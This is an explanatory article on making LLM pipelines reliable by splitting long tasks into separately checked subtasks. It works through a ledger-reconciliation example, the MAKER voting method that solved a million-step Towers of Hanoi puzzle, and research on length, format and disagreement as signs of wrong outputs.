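# Detecting unreliable LLM outputs by splitting tasks into separately checked subtasks

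## What does it mean to flag an unreliable output in a divided task?

Large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate text, get some steps wrong when people give them long jobs such as bookkeeping, writing software or reading thousands of records. One way to limit the effect of these errors is to divide the job into subtasks, each small enough for a single request, and check every result before anything else depends on it. Flagging a suspect result means marking it so that the rest of the system doesn't use it. The system can then ask the model again, or pass the subtask to a stronger model or a person.

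### Calls, context and chance

A call is one request to a model together with the response. Its context is everything the model has to work with, including the instructions, the data, and whatever it has already written in that response. Nothing carries over from earlier calls unless the system pastes it in, and this transfer is called a handoff. Isolation means giving a call only what its subtask needs and leaving out the history, which also keeps the context short.

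The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn; at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. If the model gives the correct digit a 95% probability and a wrong one 5% in the middle of a sum, about one run in twenty will take the wrong digit. The rest of the response then builds on that digit because it has become part of the context. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another.

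Some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers round long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The effect on final scores can be small. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for LLM systems, ran the same 1,540 questions through the same pipeline six times at temperature 0, and the number of right answers varied by 13. Some of that variation may come from the automatic judge that graded the answers.

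Answers to open-ended questions vary far more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked it three questions, such as what the top three complaints were, ten times each. When they compared pairs of answers to the same question, about three quarters of the themes in one answer had no counterpart in the other. They add that stability doesn't show an answer is correct, since a system can repeat the same wrong one.

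Variation between a model's repeated answers is a nuisance, but asking again would be pointless without it. It is also some indication of reliability. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs with four models, models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different courses of action, and 41–65% of the time on tasks where they took four or more. Part of that gap arises because hard tasks produce both more variation and more errors.

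### How errors compound

If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps are correct with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy and 100 steps, that is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so a model that does very well on separate questions would still make at least one error in nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 100 right | All 1,000 right |
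|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in MAKER, a system that completed a puzzle of over a million moves.

The formula is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty, errors cluster, and a later step sometimes repairs an earlier one. It also applies only when every step must be right. A hundred unrelated questions answered at 99% accuracy yield one wrong answer on average, and the other answers are still usable. Splitting a task does not by itself change the overall success rate. A task split into a hundred calls, each 99% accurate, fails exactly as often as one long call whose hundred steps are each 99% accurate. Any gain has to come from higher accuracy on each step or from what the system does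 between calls.

### The loop, on a ledger

Suppose a firm wants to reconcile its ledger with its bank statement, which means matching each payment on the statement to its entry in the ledger. A bookkeeper could paste both documents into a single LLM call and ask for all the matches. To divide the task, the bookkeeper would use a separate call for each payment.

The first line is a payment of £84.50 to Harbor Supplies on 2 March. The system sends the model that line, the ledger entries that are still unmatched, and the matching rules. The model returns an entry number, which a checker then inspects. A checker can be a program, a test, another model or a person, but a short program is enough here. It checks that the entry exists, is still unmatched, has the same amount, and is dated within seven days of the payment. If the answer passes, the system accepts it, removes the entry from the unmatched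 list, and moves to the next line.

Say the model returns entry 1121, which is for £48.50. The amounts differ, so the program flags the answer, and the system discards it and asks the same question again, which is called resampling. The second attempt gives entry 1107, for £84.50, and it passes. The system never sends the wrong answer to a later call. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) describes a programming system that follows this rule by keeping the output of failed subtasks out of the shared record that later subtasks read. Retries there cost 51.7% less than with one undivided call, because only the failed part ran again. The saving depends on being able to rerun that part alone. In one test case, a more rigid pipeline, in which one failure caused a cascade of reruns, cost 80.5% more than the undivided call.

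Nobody has entered the 5 March bank fee of £15 in the books, so the program will reject any entry the model proposes. The loop therefore needs a limit, so that after, say, three flagged attempts the system escalates the payment to a bookkeeper, who adds the missing entry.

The program accepts a wrong match for the payment of 9 March. The ledger holds two courier invoices for £120, one dated 3 March and one dated 10 March. The payment belongs to the earlier invoice, but the model picks the later one. That invoice passes the check because it exists in the ledger, has not been matched to another payment, has the right amount and is dated a day after the payment. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind mathematically and defines an accepted result as one that passed the check, whether or not it is correct.

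### Counting what a check catches

Take 1,000 payments and a model that matches 99% of them correctly. An invented but plausible checker might sort its first answers like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right output | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Accepted-output error is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 2 of 980, or about 0.2%. Low precision wastes the time of whoever handles the flags, while wrong outputs that are accepted remain in the firm's work.

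Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall but only 1% precision. If a checker flags nothing, its accepted-output error is 1%, which looks low but is just the model's own error rate. The figures also depend on the difficulty of the work. Suppose the same checker were used on a messier ledger, where the model got 100 of 1,000 payments wrong. If it still caught 80% of the wrong answers and flagged the same small fraction of right ones, its precision would rise to 88%, but its accepted-output error would also rise, to 2.2%.

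In a chain of dependent steps with a check after each, it is the accepted-output error that compounds. At 0.2% per step, 100 steps all come out right about 82% of the time instead of 37%, provided that resampled answers pass with the same error rate and that people get the escalated ones right. How low does the figure have to go? Liu and colleagues derive a threshold for the worst case, in which no later step repairs an earlier mistake. To complete $N$ steps correctly with probability $1-\delta$, the accepted-output error must stay below

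$$1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}.$$

For 100 steps and 95% reliability that comes to about 0.05%, or one accepted answer in 2,000.

Checks in actual use can accept many wrong outputs. *Can You Check That?* (2026) evaluates Touchstone, a tool for managing computer networks that keeps a local model's output if it passes a check and otherwise sends the item to the stronger GPT-5.5. On a task that produces network policies, 5.6% of the accepted outputs were wrong. The check for that task caught invented entities and missing clauses but could not establish that the policy had the intended meaning. The error rate among accepted outputs was 14.4% on another task, and 27.7% and 30.0% on two collections of system logs. Touchstone's items did not form a chain, but in a chain of a hundred steps, even a 5.6% error rate at each step would leave only a 0.3% chance that every step was right.

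Terminology varies across the literature. Ought (2020), a research organisation, had each human judge look at one step of an argument about a film review, without seeing the others, and rejected the whole argument if any step looked weak. It counted a *true* claim as a positive, so its "precision" is the share of accepted claims that were true. With two-level arguments, and with settings chosen after the fact, the procedure accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of them true, for a reported precision of 91%, or an accepted-output error of 9% in the terms used here. It flagged 24 of the 25 false claims, a recall of 96%, but also 14 of the 24 true ones, so the precision of its flags was 63%.

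### Detecting, locating and correcting

Suppose a firm's books end the month £36 away from the bank's closing balance. Comparing the two balances detects an error but does not show which line is wrong. A bookkeeper might suspect swapped digits, since swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and look for an 84 that should be a 48. Finding the line locates the error, and entering the right figure corrects it.

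Research on training models to grade mathematics draws the same distinction. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared graders trained on final answers alone with graders trained on human labels for every step up to the first mistake. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only the step labels show where it is. A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reduced the share of correct final answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier system.

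Dividing a task seems to show where a problem is without extra work, since a flag on one payment identifies that payment. *VReAct* (2026), a design for LLM systems that use tools, extends this idea from single steps to the whole plan. It pairs each check with exactly one level of the job (the request, the division into subtasks, or the individual step), so that a failed check shows at which level the failure arose.

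That inference fails when an earlier check has accepted a wrong match. The courier's second payment of £120 arrives on 16 March, and the only £120 entry still unmatched is the invoice of 3 March, which is thirteen days old. The program flags every attempt to use it. Retrying doesn't help, because the mistake is in a match the program accepted a week earlier, and somebody has to undo that match first.

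When the fault is in the flagged subtask, correcting it can take little computation, and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The system only has to generate another answer and check whether it is acceptable. Liu and colleagues give the example of a calculation that derives a formula, substitutes the values and computes a result. If the first two steps pass their checks and the third fails, the system can repeat the third alone.

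### Where the idea came from

The idea of giving small pieces of a problem to workers who never see the whole came from research on supervising AI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person should split a hard question into subquestions, have independent copies of a model answer them, and train the model on the combined answer. Their experiments used toy problems and replaced the person with a hand-written program. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project, which included the film-review experiment, studied the same idea with human workers. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought argued for supervising the steps of a process instead of its outcomes, partly because many long tasks, such as forecasts over decades, have no outcome available to check.

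Prompting methods divided tasks for a different purpose, to solve harder problems. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list the subproblems and solve them in order, with earlier answers included in each new prompt. The model correctly joined the last letters of twelve words 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% when it reasoned through the list in one response. The calls were not isolated, and nothing checked the intermediate answers, so a letter dropped at one step would remain missing in later steps. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each kind of subtask its own handler, which a developer could debug separately or replace with an ordinary program.

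## How does splitting a task make errors detectable?

A wrong step in the middle of a long response usually looks much like the right steps around it. When the task is split so that each call covers one small step, the system's designer knows roughly how long the answer should be and what form it should take, so a rambling or garbled answer stands out. The system can also ask for the same step twice and check whether the two answers match exactly. Discarding an answer wastes only one step's worth of computing. Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER around these properties, and their paper gives the fullest account of the mechanism, with an algorithm, a formula for its reliability and a test run of over a million steps.

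### A puzzle with no room for error

The test was the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

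LLMs do badly at the Towers of Hanoi puzzle when they have to write all the moves in a single response. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), after which the success rate fell to zero. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports complete failure beyond about eight disks for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

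Whether a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. If a model can't keep following the method on long problems, a new attempt will fail for the same reason. If it makes occasional random slips, a new attempt will probably be right where the old one was wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers evidence for random slips. In its experiment, models had to follow an explicit algorithm to give the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks were labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. The results fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate, with no breakdown of reasoning.

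Random slips are also especially damaging in one long run, because they often go uncorrected and more errors tend to follow. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes made by LLM agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Agents recovered from a first mistake in only 30.5% of runs and never detected it in 38.5%. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step, though some of that increase may come from hard tasks, where any step is more likely to fail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

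Isolation keeps faulty working out of the next call, but a wrong result that the system has accepted still goes into the next prompt.

### One call per move

MAKER uses a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, with no other history. The strategy is to move disk 1, the smallest, one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. The response has to give the move and the resulting position, each in a fixed format.

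At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had shifted disk 2, so the strategy called for moving disk 1. One response moved it from the first peg to the second and listed the disks now on each peg. At 256 tokens, it was among the shortest answers in the first round of sampling. The new position matters as much as the move because the next prompt has to include it. Reporting the position also adds a possible error that a single call listing only moves would avoid.

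The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. The system sends the prompt for the current step and receives a response.
2. A parser, which is a program that extracts the answer from the text, looks for signs of trouble. If the response is too long or breaks the format, the system discards it and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.
3. Any other response counts as one vote for the answer it contains, meaning the move and the resulting position together.
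4. The system collects votes until one answer has $k$ more than any other. It then adds that answer's move to the solution and puts its position into the prompt for the next step.

With $k=3$, the system accepts an answer after three votes if the first three agree. If the votes arrive in the order A, A, B, A, A, then A's lead goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and the system accepts A after five votes. Easy steps therefore finish quickly, while contested ones get more samples. The rule follows the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that collects observations only until the evidence reaches a chosen strength.

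A response to step 539,011 shows the kind of problem the parser is meant to catch. It treated disk 2 as free to move, though disk 2 lay under disk 1, and so listed three legal moves where the strategy guarantees exactly one. The reasoning then went in circles ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until the response hit a limit of 2,048 tokens partway through its answer. In the full run, the error rate rose steeply among responses longer than about 700 tokens. An extra two thousand tokens would not stand out in a single response that covered thousands of moves.

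The parser checks that a move consists of three whole numbers and that the position lists each of the disks 1 to 20 exactly once, but it doesn't check whether the move is legal. A short program could do that, just as one checked the bookkeeper's matches. Meyerson and colleagues instead rely on agreement between samples, which can also serve as a check when nobody knows how to write such a program. This requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Exact comparison is enough for disk moves. For answers that can be worded in different ways, they suggest that another LLM could judge whether two versions mean the same thing.

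### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose a response that passes the parser is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong responses give the same answer. This is the worst case, because a wrong answer is less likely to get ahead when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

The lead of the right answer over the wrong one starts at zero. Each vote raises it by one with probability $p$ or lowers it by one with probability $1-p$, and voting stops when the lead reaches $+k$ or $-k$. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with $k$ coins each and bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left.

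A symmetry gives the answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If the sequence contains $n$ wrong votes, it must contain $n+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Now swap every vote in it, right for wrong and wrong for right. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$. The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of

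$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k,$$

and $n$ has dropped out. Since every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, a right decision is more likely than a wrong one by the same factor. The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{right decision}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If a single answer is correct with probability $p=0.999$, the odds in its favour are 999 to 1. A lead of two votes raises the odds to about a million to one, and a lead of three to about a billion to one. A voting checker that accepts an answer only when it leads by $k=3$ votes therefore has an error rate of about one in a billion among the outputs it accepts.

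For a task of $s$ steps, every decision has to be right:

$$P(\text{whole task right}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

To find the smallest lead that reaches a target probability $t$, set this expression to at least $t$ and solve for $k$. Raising both sides to the power $-1/s$ turns the condition into

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k \le t^{-1/s}-1.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half and so reverses the inequality, gives

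$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For 20 disks, $s$ is 1,048,575. With a target of 95%, $t^{-1/s}-1$ is about $4.9\times10^{-8}$, so the system can make only about one wrong decision in 20 million and still meet the target. The logarithm of $t^{-1/s}-1$ is $-16.83$. At 99.9% accuracy, the denominator is $-6.91$, and the ratio of 2.44 rounds up to a lead of 3. At 90%, the denominator is $-2.20$, and the ratio of 7.66 rounds up to a lead of 8.

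Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by $2p-1$ on average, so reaching a lead of $k$ takes an average of about $k/(2p-1)$ votes.

| Accuracy per response | Lead required | Average votes per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 95.9% |

The last column exceeds 95% because $k$ has to be a whole number, so it is rounded up. With 99.9% accuracy, rounding down to a lead of 2 would reduce the chance of completing the whole puzzle to about 35%.

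Without voting, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would have practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Three samples per step are enough to make success very likely, and the required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$. A task a thousand times longer, with over a billion steps, would need a lead of 4. The total number of samples therefore grows in proportion to $s\ln s$. The samples for each step can run at the same time, so running time grows only in proportion to $s$.

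Red-flagging fits into the same calculation. If the parser accepts a share $v$ of the responses, each vote requires an average of $1/v$ responses, so discarding one response in twenty adds about 5% to the number needed. If a stricter parser raised the accuracy of the remaining responses from 99% to 99.9%, the required lead would drop from 4 to 3. The stricter parser would then reduce the total number of responses needed as long as it discarded fewer than about a quarter of them.

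### Why longer pieces stop agreeing

A system could also collect votes on longer pieces of a task or on complete solutions, but two long answers rarely match.

If each call covers $m$ steps, the whole response is right with probability $p^m$. At 99% accuracy and 100 steps per call, that is 37%, so two samples agree only about 13% of the time and most pieces would look suspect. With one step per call, two samples disagree only about 2% of the time, and each disagreement points to a single move. A system could compare two 100-move answers line by line and find where they first differ, but after that point the disks are in different positions, so the later moves can't be checked against each other.

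Meyerson and colleagues work out what this does to the cost. They set the fully right response against one rival, a response with a single error at a particular step. That rival has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The right answer is still ahead of it by a factor of $p/(1-p)$, exactly as with single steps, so a given lead provides the same protection in each race as before. But most long responses contain some other combination of errors and add nothing to either side. The share of responses that do count is

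$$p^m+(1-p)p^{m-1} = p^{m-1}.$$

If one step costs $c$ to generate, a response costs $cm$ and a useful vote costs $cm/p^{m-1}$. Multiplying by the votes needed per piece and by the number of pieces, $s/m$, gives the cost of the whole task:

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

Because $m$ is an exponent, the cost rises exponentially with the length of the pieces. For fixed $k$, the table shows the task's cost as a multiple of its cost with one step per call.

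| Steps per call | Fully right at 99% | Cost multiple at 99% | Fully right at 99.9% | Cost multiple at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22,900 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | practically none | astronomical | 0.005% | 22,100 |

If a model attempted the whole puzzle in one response at 99.9% accuracy per step, fewer than one response in $10^{455}$ would be fully correct, so voting on complete solutions is infeasible.

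The table also shows that the increase is slight until pieces are long enough that most contain an error. A model with 99.9% accuracy could take ten moves at a time for about 1% more. The formula leaves out the cost of repeating the instructions in every prompt. Longer pieces reduce that cost, and the saving might be more than the extra 1%. Two other simplifications make long pieces look better than they are. The formula keeps accuracy per step constant, although the authors expect it to fall as a response grows and its context fills up. It also includes only one wrong alternative to the right answer, whereas a hundred-step piece has at least a hundred different single-error versions, any of which might win. The mathematics is therefore a strong argument against very long pieces but a weak one for using single steps.

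*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a related principle by analysing groups of agents with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which protect data against noise. In its model, a long chain of reasoning can stay reliable if the agents divide it into smaller claims and cross-check each one. The paper describes the similarity to MAKER as only structural. Its theory covers checks that never certify a false claim, whereas MAKER's voting always has some chance of settling on a wrong answer.

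### Picking a model

All these calculations require a value for $p$, so Meyerson and colleagues measured it before starting the full run. They drew steps at random, gave the model the correct position and previous move for each, and compared its answer with the correct one. Because the strategy is known, a program can work out the right move at any point, and they could request answers for many steps at once without waiting for earlier ones. In these trials they allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response and used a parser that repaired common formatting mistakes where it could.

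In the trials, the error rate per step hardly changed as the number of disks increased, which suggests that individual moves do not get harder. A single call fails as the puzzle grows because the list of moves gets longer.

The best choice was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Among the commercial models, it had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task, although gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if they had made no errors, because the puzzle requires over a million calls. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download and run, had an even lower projected cost, but the team found its hosting service less reliable than OpenAI's.

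Voting works only if repeated attempts go wrong in different places. To test this, the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and the model got no step wrong both times. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because at an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one-in-five chance of recurring, the two runs would show no overlap about a tenth of the time.

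### The million-step run

For the full puzzle, the team set $k$ to 3 and cut the maximum response length to 750 tokens. A stricter parser discarded malformed answers, which the earlier parser had tried to repair. The system sampled the first answer to each step at temperature 0 and later ones at 0.1. Such low temperatures make the model give its preferred answer more consistently, which reduces errors if that answer is right but increases them if it is wrong. For example, if a model at temperature 1 would choose one token 60% of the time and another 40%, it chooses the first about 98% of the time at temperature 0.1.

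MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With at least three votes per step, that took more than 3.1 million calls.

Most steps were decided in the minimum three rounds of voting. After that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts, and the later rounds added almost nothing to the total cost. The team also found that a simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins regardless of its lead, would have solved the puzzle.

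A few steps needed more than five rounds, and step 10,241 needed 18. At that step, the second peg held only disk 13. The third held eleven disks, with 14 at the bottom and 2 on top, and the prompt listed them from the bottom up. Disk 1 had just moved, so the only legal move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some responses did this, but others mistook disk 14, the first number in the list, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

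The sample responses that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce contain two versions of the same illegal move. Disk 13 is at the beginning of the third peg's list in one version and at the end in the other. Because each vote covers the resulting position as well as the move, the two versions counted as different answers and split the wrong vote. If the system had compared only the moves, their votes would have counted together against the right answer. Both versions also passed the strict parser, since each listed all twenty disks exactly once. The right answer eventually led by three votes, and its lead kept growing when the team then drew more samples.

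It is unclear why this step was so difficult, since many other positions require the same kind of reading. Meyerson and colleagues say that a few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason. They also measured how often the first two votes on a step were both wrong. This should have happened once or twice in the whole run if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. It happened far more often with a long token limit and the forgiving parser, and red-flagging removed some of the excess.

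### What the puzzle supplied

Cognizant accurately describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so no call required looking ahead or choosing between approaches. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate a model's ability to carry out instructions from its ability to work out what to do. They also decided in advance how to split the task into steps, although they report a small trial on multiplication in which models proposed the split themselves.

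The puzzle is unusually easy to hand over from one call to the next because three short lists of numbers and the previous move contain all the relevant history, however many moves came before. A programmer halfway through a large software change could not summarize the state of the work so completely.

The formulas also assume that every step is about equally hard, which is nearly true of the Towers of Hanoi. Half of all moves just shift disk 1 to the next peg. For the rest, the model has to find the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1, whether at the start of the puzzle or half a million moves in.

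The most important condition for voting is that the right answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one, because voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. With only two candidates, $p$ must be above one half, but it can be lower if the wrong answers are spread over several candidates. If the model gives the right answer to one step 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a lead of 3 votes picks the right answer 77% of the time. That one step would cut the chance of completing the entire puzzle from 99.9% to about 77%, though a larger lead would help. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, raising the lead from 3 to 8 lowers the chance of selecting it from 23% to about 4%.

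*LEAD* (2026) found that voting on single steps was insufficient for another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where errors are concentrated on a few hard moves. An average error rate measured in advance can easily miss such moves. A random sample of 10,000 steps covers about 1% of the 20-disk puzzle, so it would have about a 99% chance of missing a single step on which the model preferred a wrong answer.

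## Which signs in an output suggest that it is wrong?

An answer may be wrong if it is far too long, breaks the required format, or differs from a second attempt at the same subtask. A system can detect these signs without subject knowledge, which helps when nobody can write a program to check the answer itself. None of them proves an error, so their value depends on how often the flagged answers are wrong and on the consequences of a false alarm.

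### Length and format in MAKER

MAKER discards responses that are too long or malformed because Meyerson and colleagues suspected that a model's bad behaviors occur together. In early experiments they noticed that when a model's reasoning became confused, it tended to become excessive and circular, and that malformed answers often came at the end of such reasoning. Both tests need only the text of the response and take almost no computation.

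The team measured the effect of length by letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. About 1 in 1,000 responses below roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 above that length. Long responses were so rare, however, that including them hardly changed the overall error rate, and the system would have needed a lead of three votes with or without them.

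Meyerson and colleagues think the flags mattered more for errors that recur on the same step, which correct votes can't easily outnumber. Discarding malformed responses instead of repairing them reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

All of this evidence comes from one run. The team re-sorted the same responses under different length limits and parsers but doesn't report a second full run without the flags, so it is unknown whether MAKER would have failed without them.

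Developers often repair a malformed answer to save the work in it. The repairing parser from MAKER's early trials took the last position it could find in the text, added a closing bracket if one was missing, and accepted the result without checking that all twenty disks were there. If the model lost disk 7 while copying the position, this parser would pass a nineteen-disk puzzle to the next call, whereas the strict parser would reject the response.

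Repairing a badly formatted response can hide a warning, even when the repair recovers the intended answer exactly, because the broken format may be the only visible sign that the reasoning went wrong earlier. Restricting a model to tokens that fit the format has the same drawback, since the output will be well formatted even when the reasoning is faulty. Repair makes more sense for one long response, where a missing bracket could otherwise waste the whole job, than for a response that covers a single move, which takes little compute to generate again.

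### What a weak flag is worth

In a hypothetical example that uses MAKER's error rates, a system produces 100,000 outputs and flags 1% of them as too long. One in ten of the flagged outputs is wrong, compared with one in a thousand of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| Right output | 900 | 98,901 | 99,801 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

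The flag catches half of all errors, which lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 0.2% to 0.1%, but nine in ten flagged outputs are correct. If the system draws a new sample for each flagged output, the false alarms cause 900 unnecessary calls and add less than 1% to the total cost. If a person instead spends three minutes reviewing each flagged output, the review takes 50 hours and finds 100 errors.

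The share of errors the flag catches also depends on how common long responses are. If long responses made up only 0.1% of outputs, with the same error rates, the flag would catch about 9% of the errors. MAKER was probably closer to this case, given how little its overall error rate changed.

### Does length predict errors elsewhere?

Researchers usually evaluate such signals by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical flag above has an AUROC of about 0.75 even though 90% of its alarms are false, so a respectable AUROC doesn't mean that a flag is precise enough for human review.

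Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether the number of tokens in a model's reasoning predicts errors, using six reasoning models and ten sets of questions. Length predicted errors about as well as asking the model how confident it was, with average AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. Length was a poor signal in the ordinary models from which the reasoning models were made, and Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training creates the link between length and errors.

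Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that conclusion. On 500 competition mathematics problems, response length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in models that reasoned at length and 0.878 in models that did not. The type of question mattered much more. AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics with open-ended answers, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where response length varies less. Althoubi also counted words of doubt such as "maybe" and "wait". For one model, this count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length, so the count had mostly reflected length.

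Both studies mixed easy and hard questions, and hard questions produce longer responses as well as more errors. Towers of Hanoi steps are nearly equal in difficulty, so an overlong response there is more likely to mean that the reasoning has gone wrong. A length limit that suits one kind of subtask may not suit another. For all eight models Althoubi tested, length predicted errors less well on other benchmarks than on the original mathematics problems, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220.

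*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared many signals on the same answers, using three open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks. It also compared answers only with others of similar length, to measure how much of each signal's success came from length.

| Signal | What the system has to do | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
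| Average uncertainty per token | Read the token probabilities | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Disagreement in meaning | Draw ten answers and group them | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | Run the model once more | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| TokUR, the sensitivity of token probabilities to small changes in the model | Run the model five more times | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Lens, internal signs of doubt combined with token uncertainty | Read activations and token probabilities | 0.711 | 0.693 |

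Length necessarily scores close to 0.5 when the answers are about equally long. TokUR's large drop is more informative because it suggests that the five extra runs mostly gave information that counting tokens would have provided without them. The better signals differ only slightly, and all of them rank many errors as less suspect than correct answers.

### Disagreement and slow votes

For short answers in a fixed format, a system can measure disagreement by counting how many different answers it gets. For free text, it first groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model, and then computes the entropy of the groups:

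$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of simply counting it. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and five different meanings give 1.61. The method requires several calls per subtask, though a system that votes has already paid for them.

Studies conflict on whether disagreement among repeated answers reveals errors in mathematics. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) drew five answers per question. Disagreement predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.731 for Llama 3 8B and 0.636 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, but on school arithmetic problems the AUROCs fell to 0.533 and 0.383. Gemma's figure is below 0.5, which means that its wrong answers tended to be more consistent than its right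 ones. Althoubi, by contrast, found agreement among eight samples to be the strongest single signal, with AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.956 for the Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and 0.805 to 0.893 on other benchmarks.

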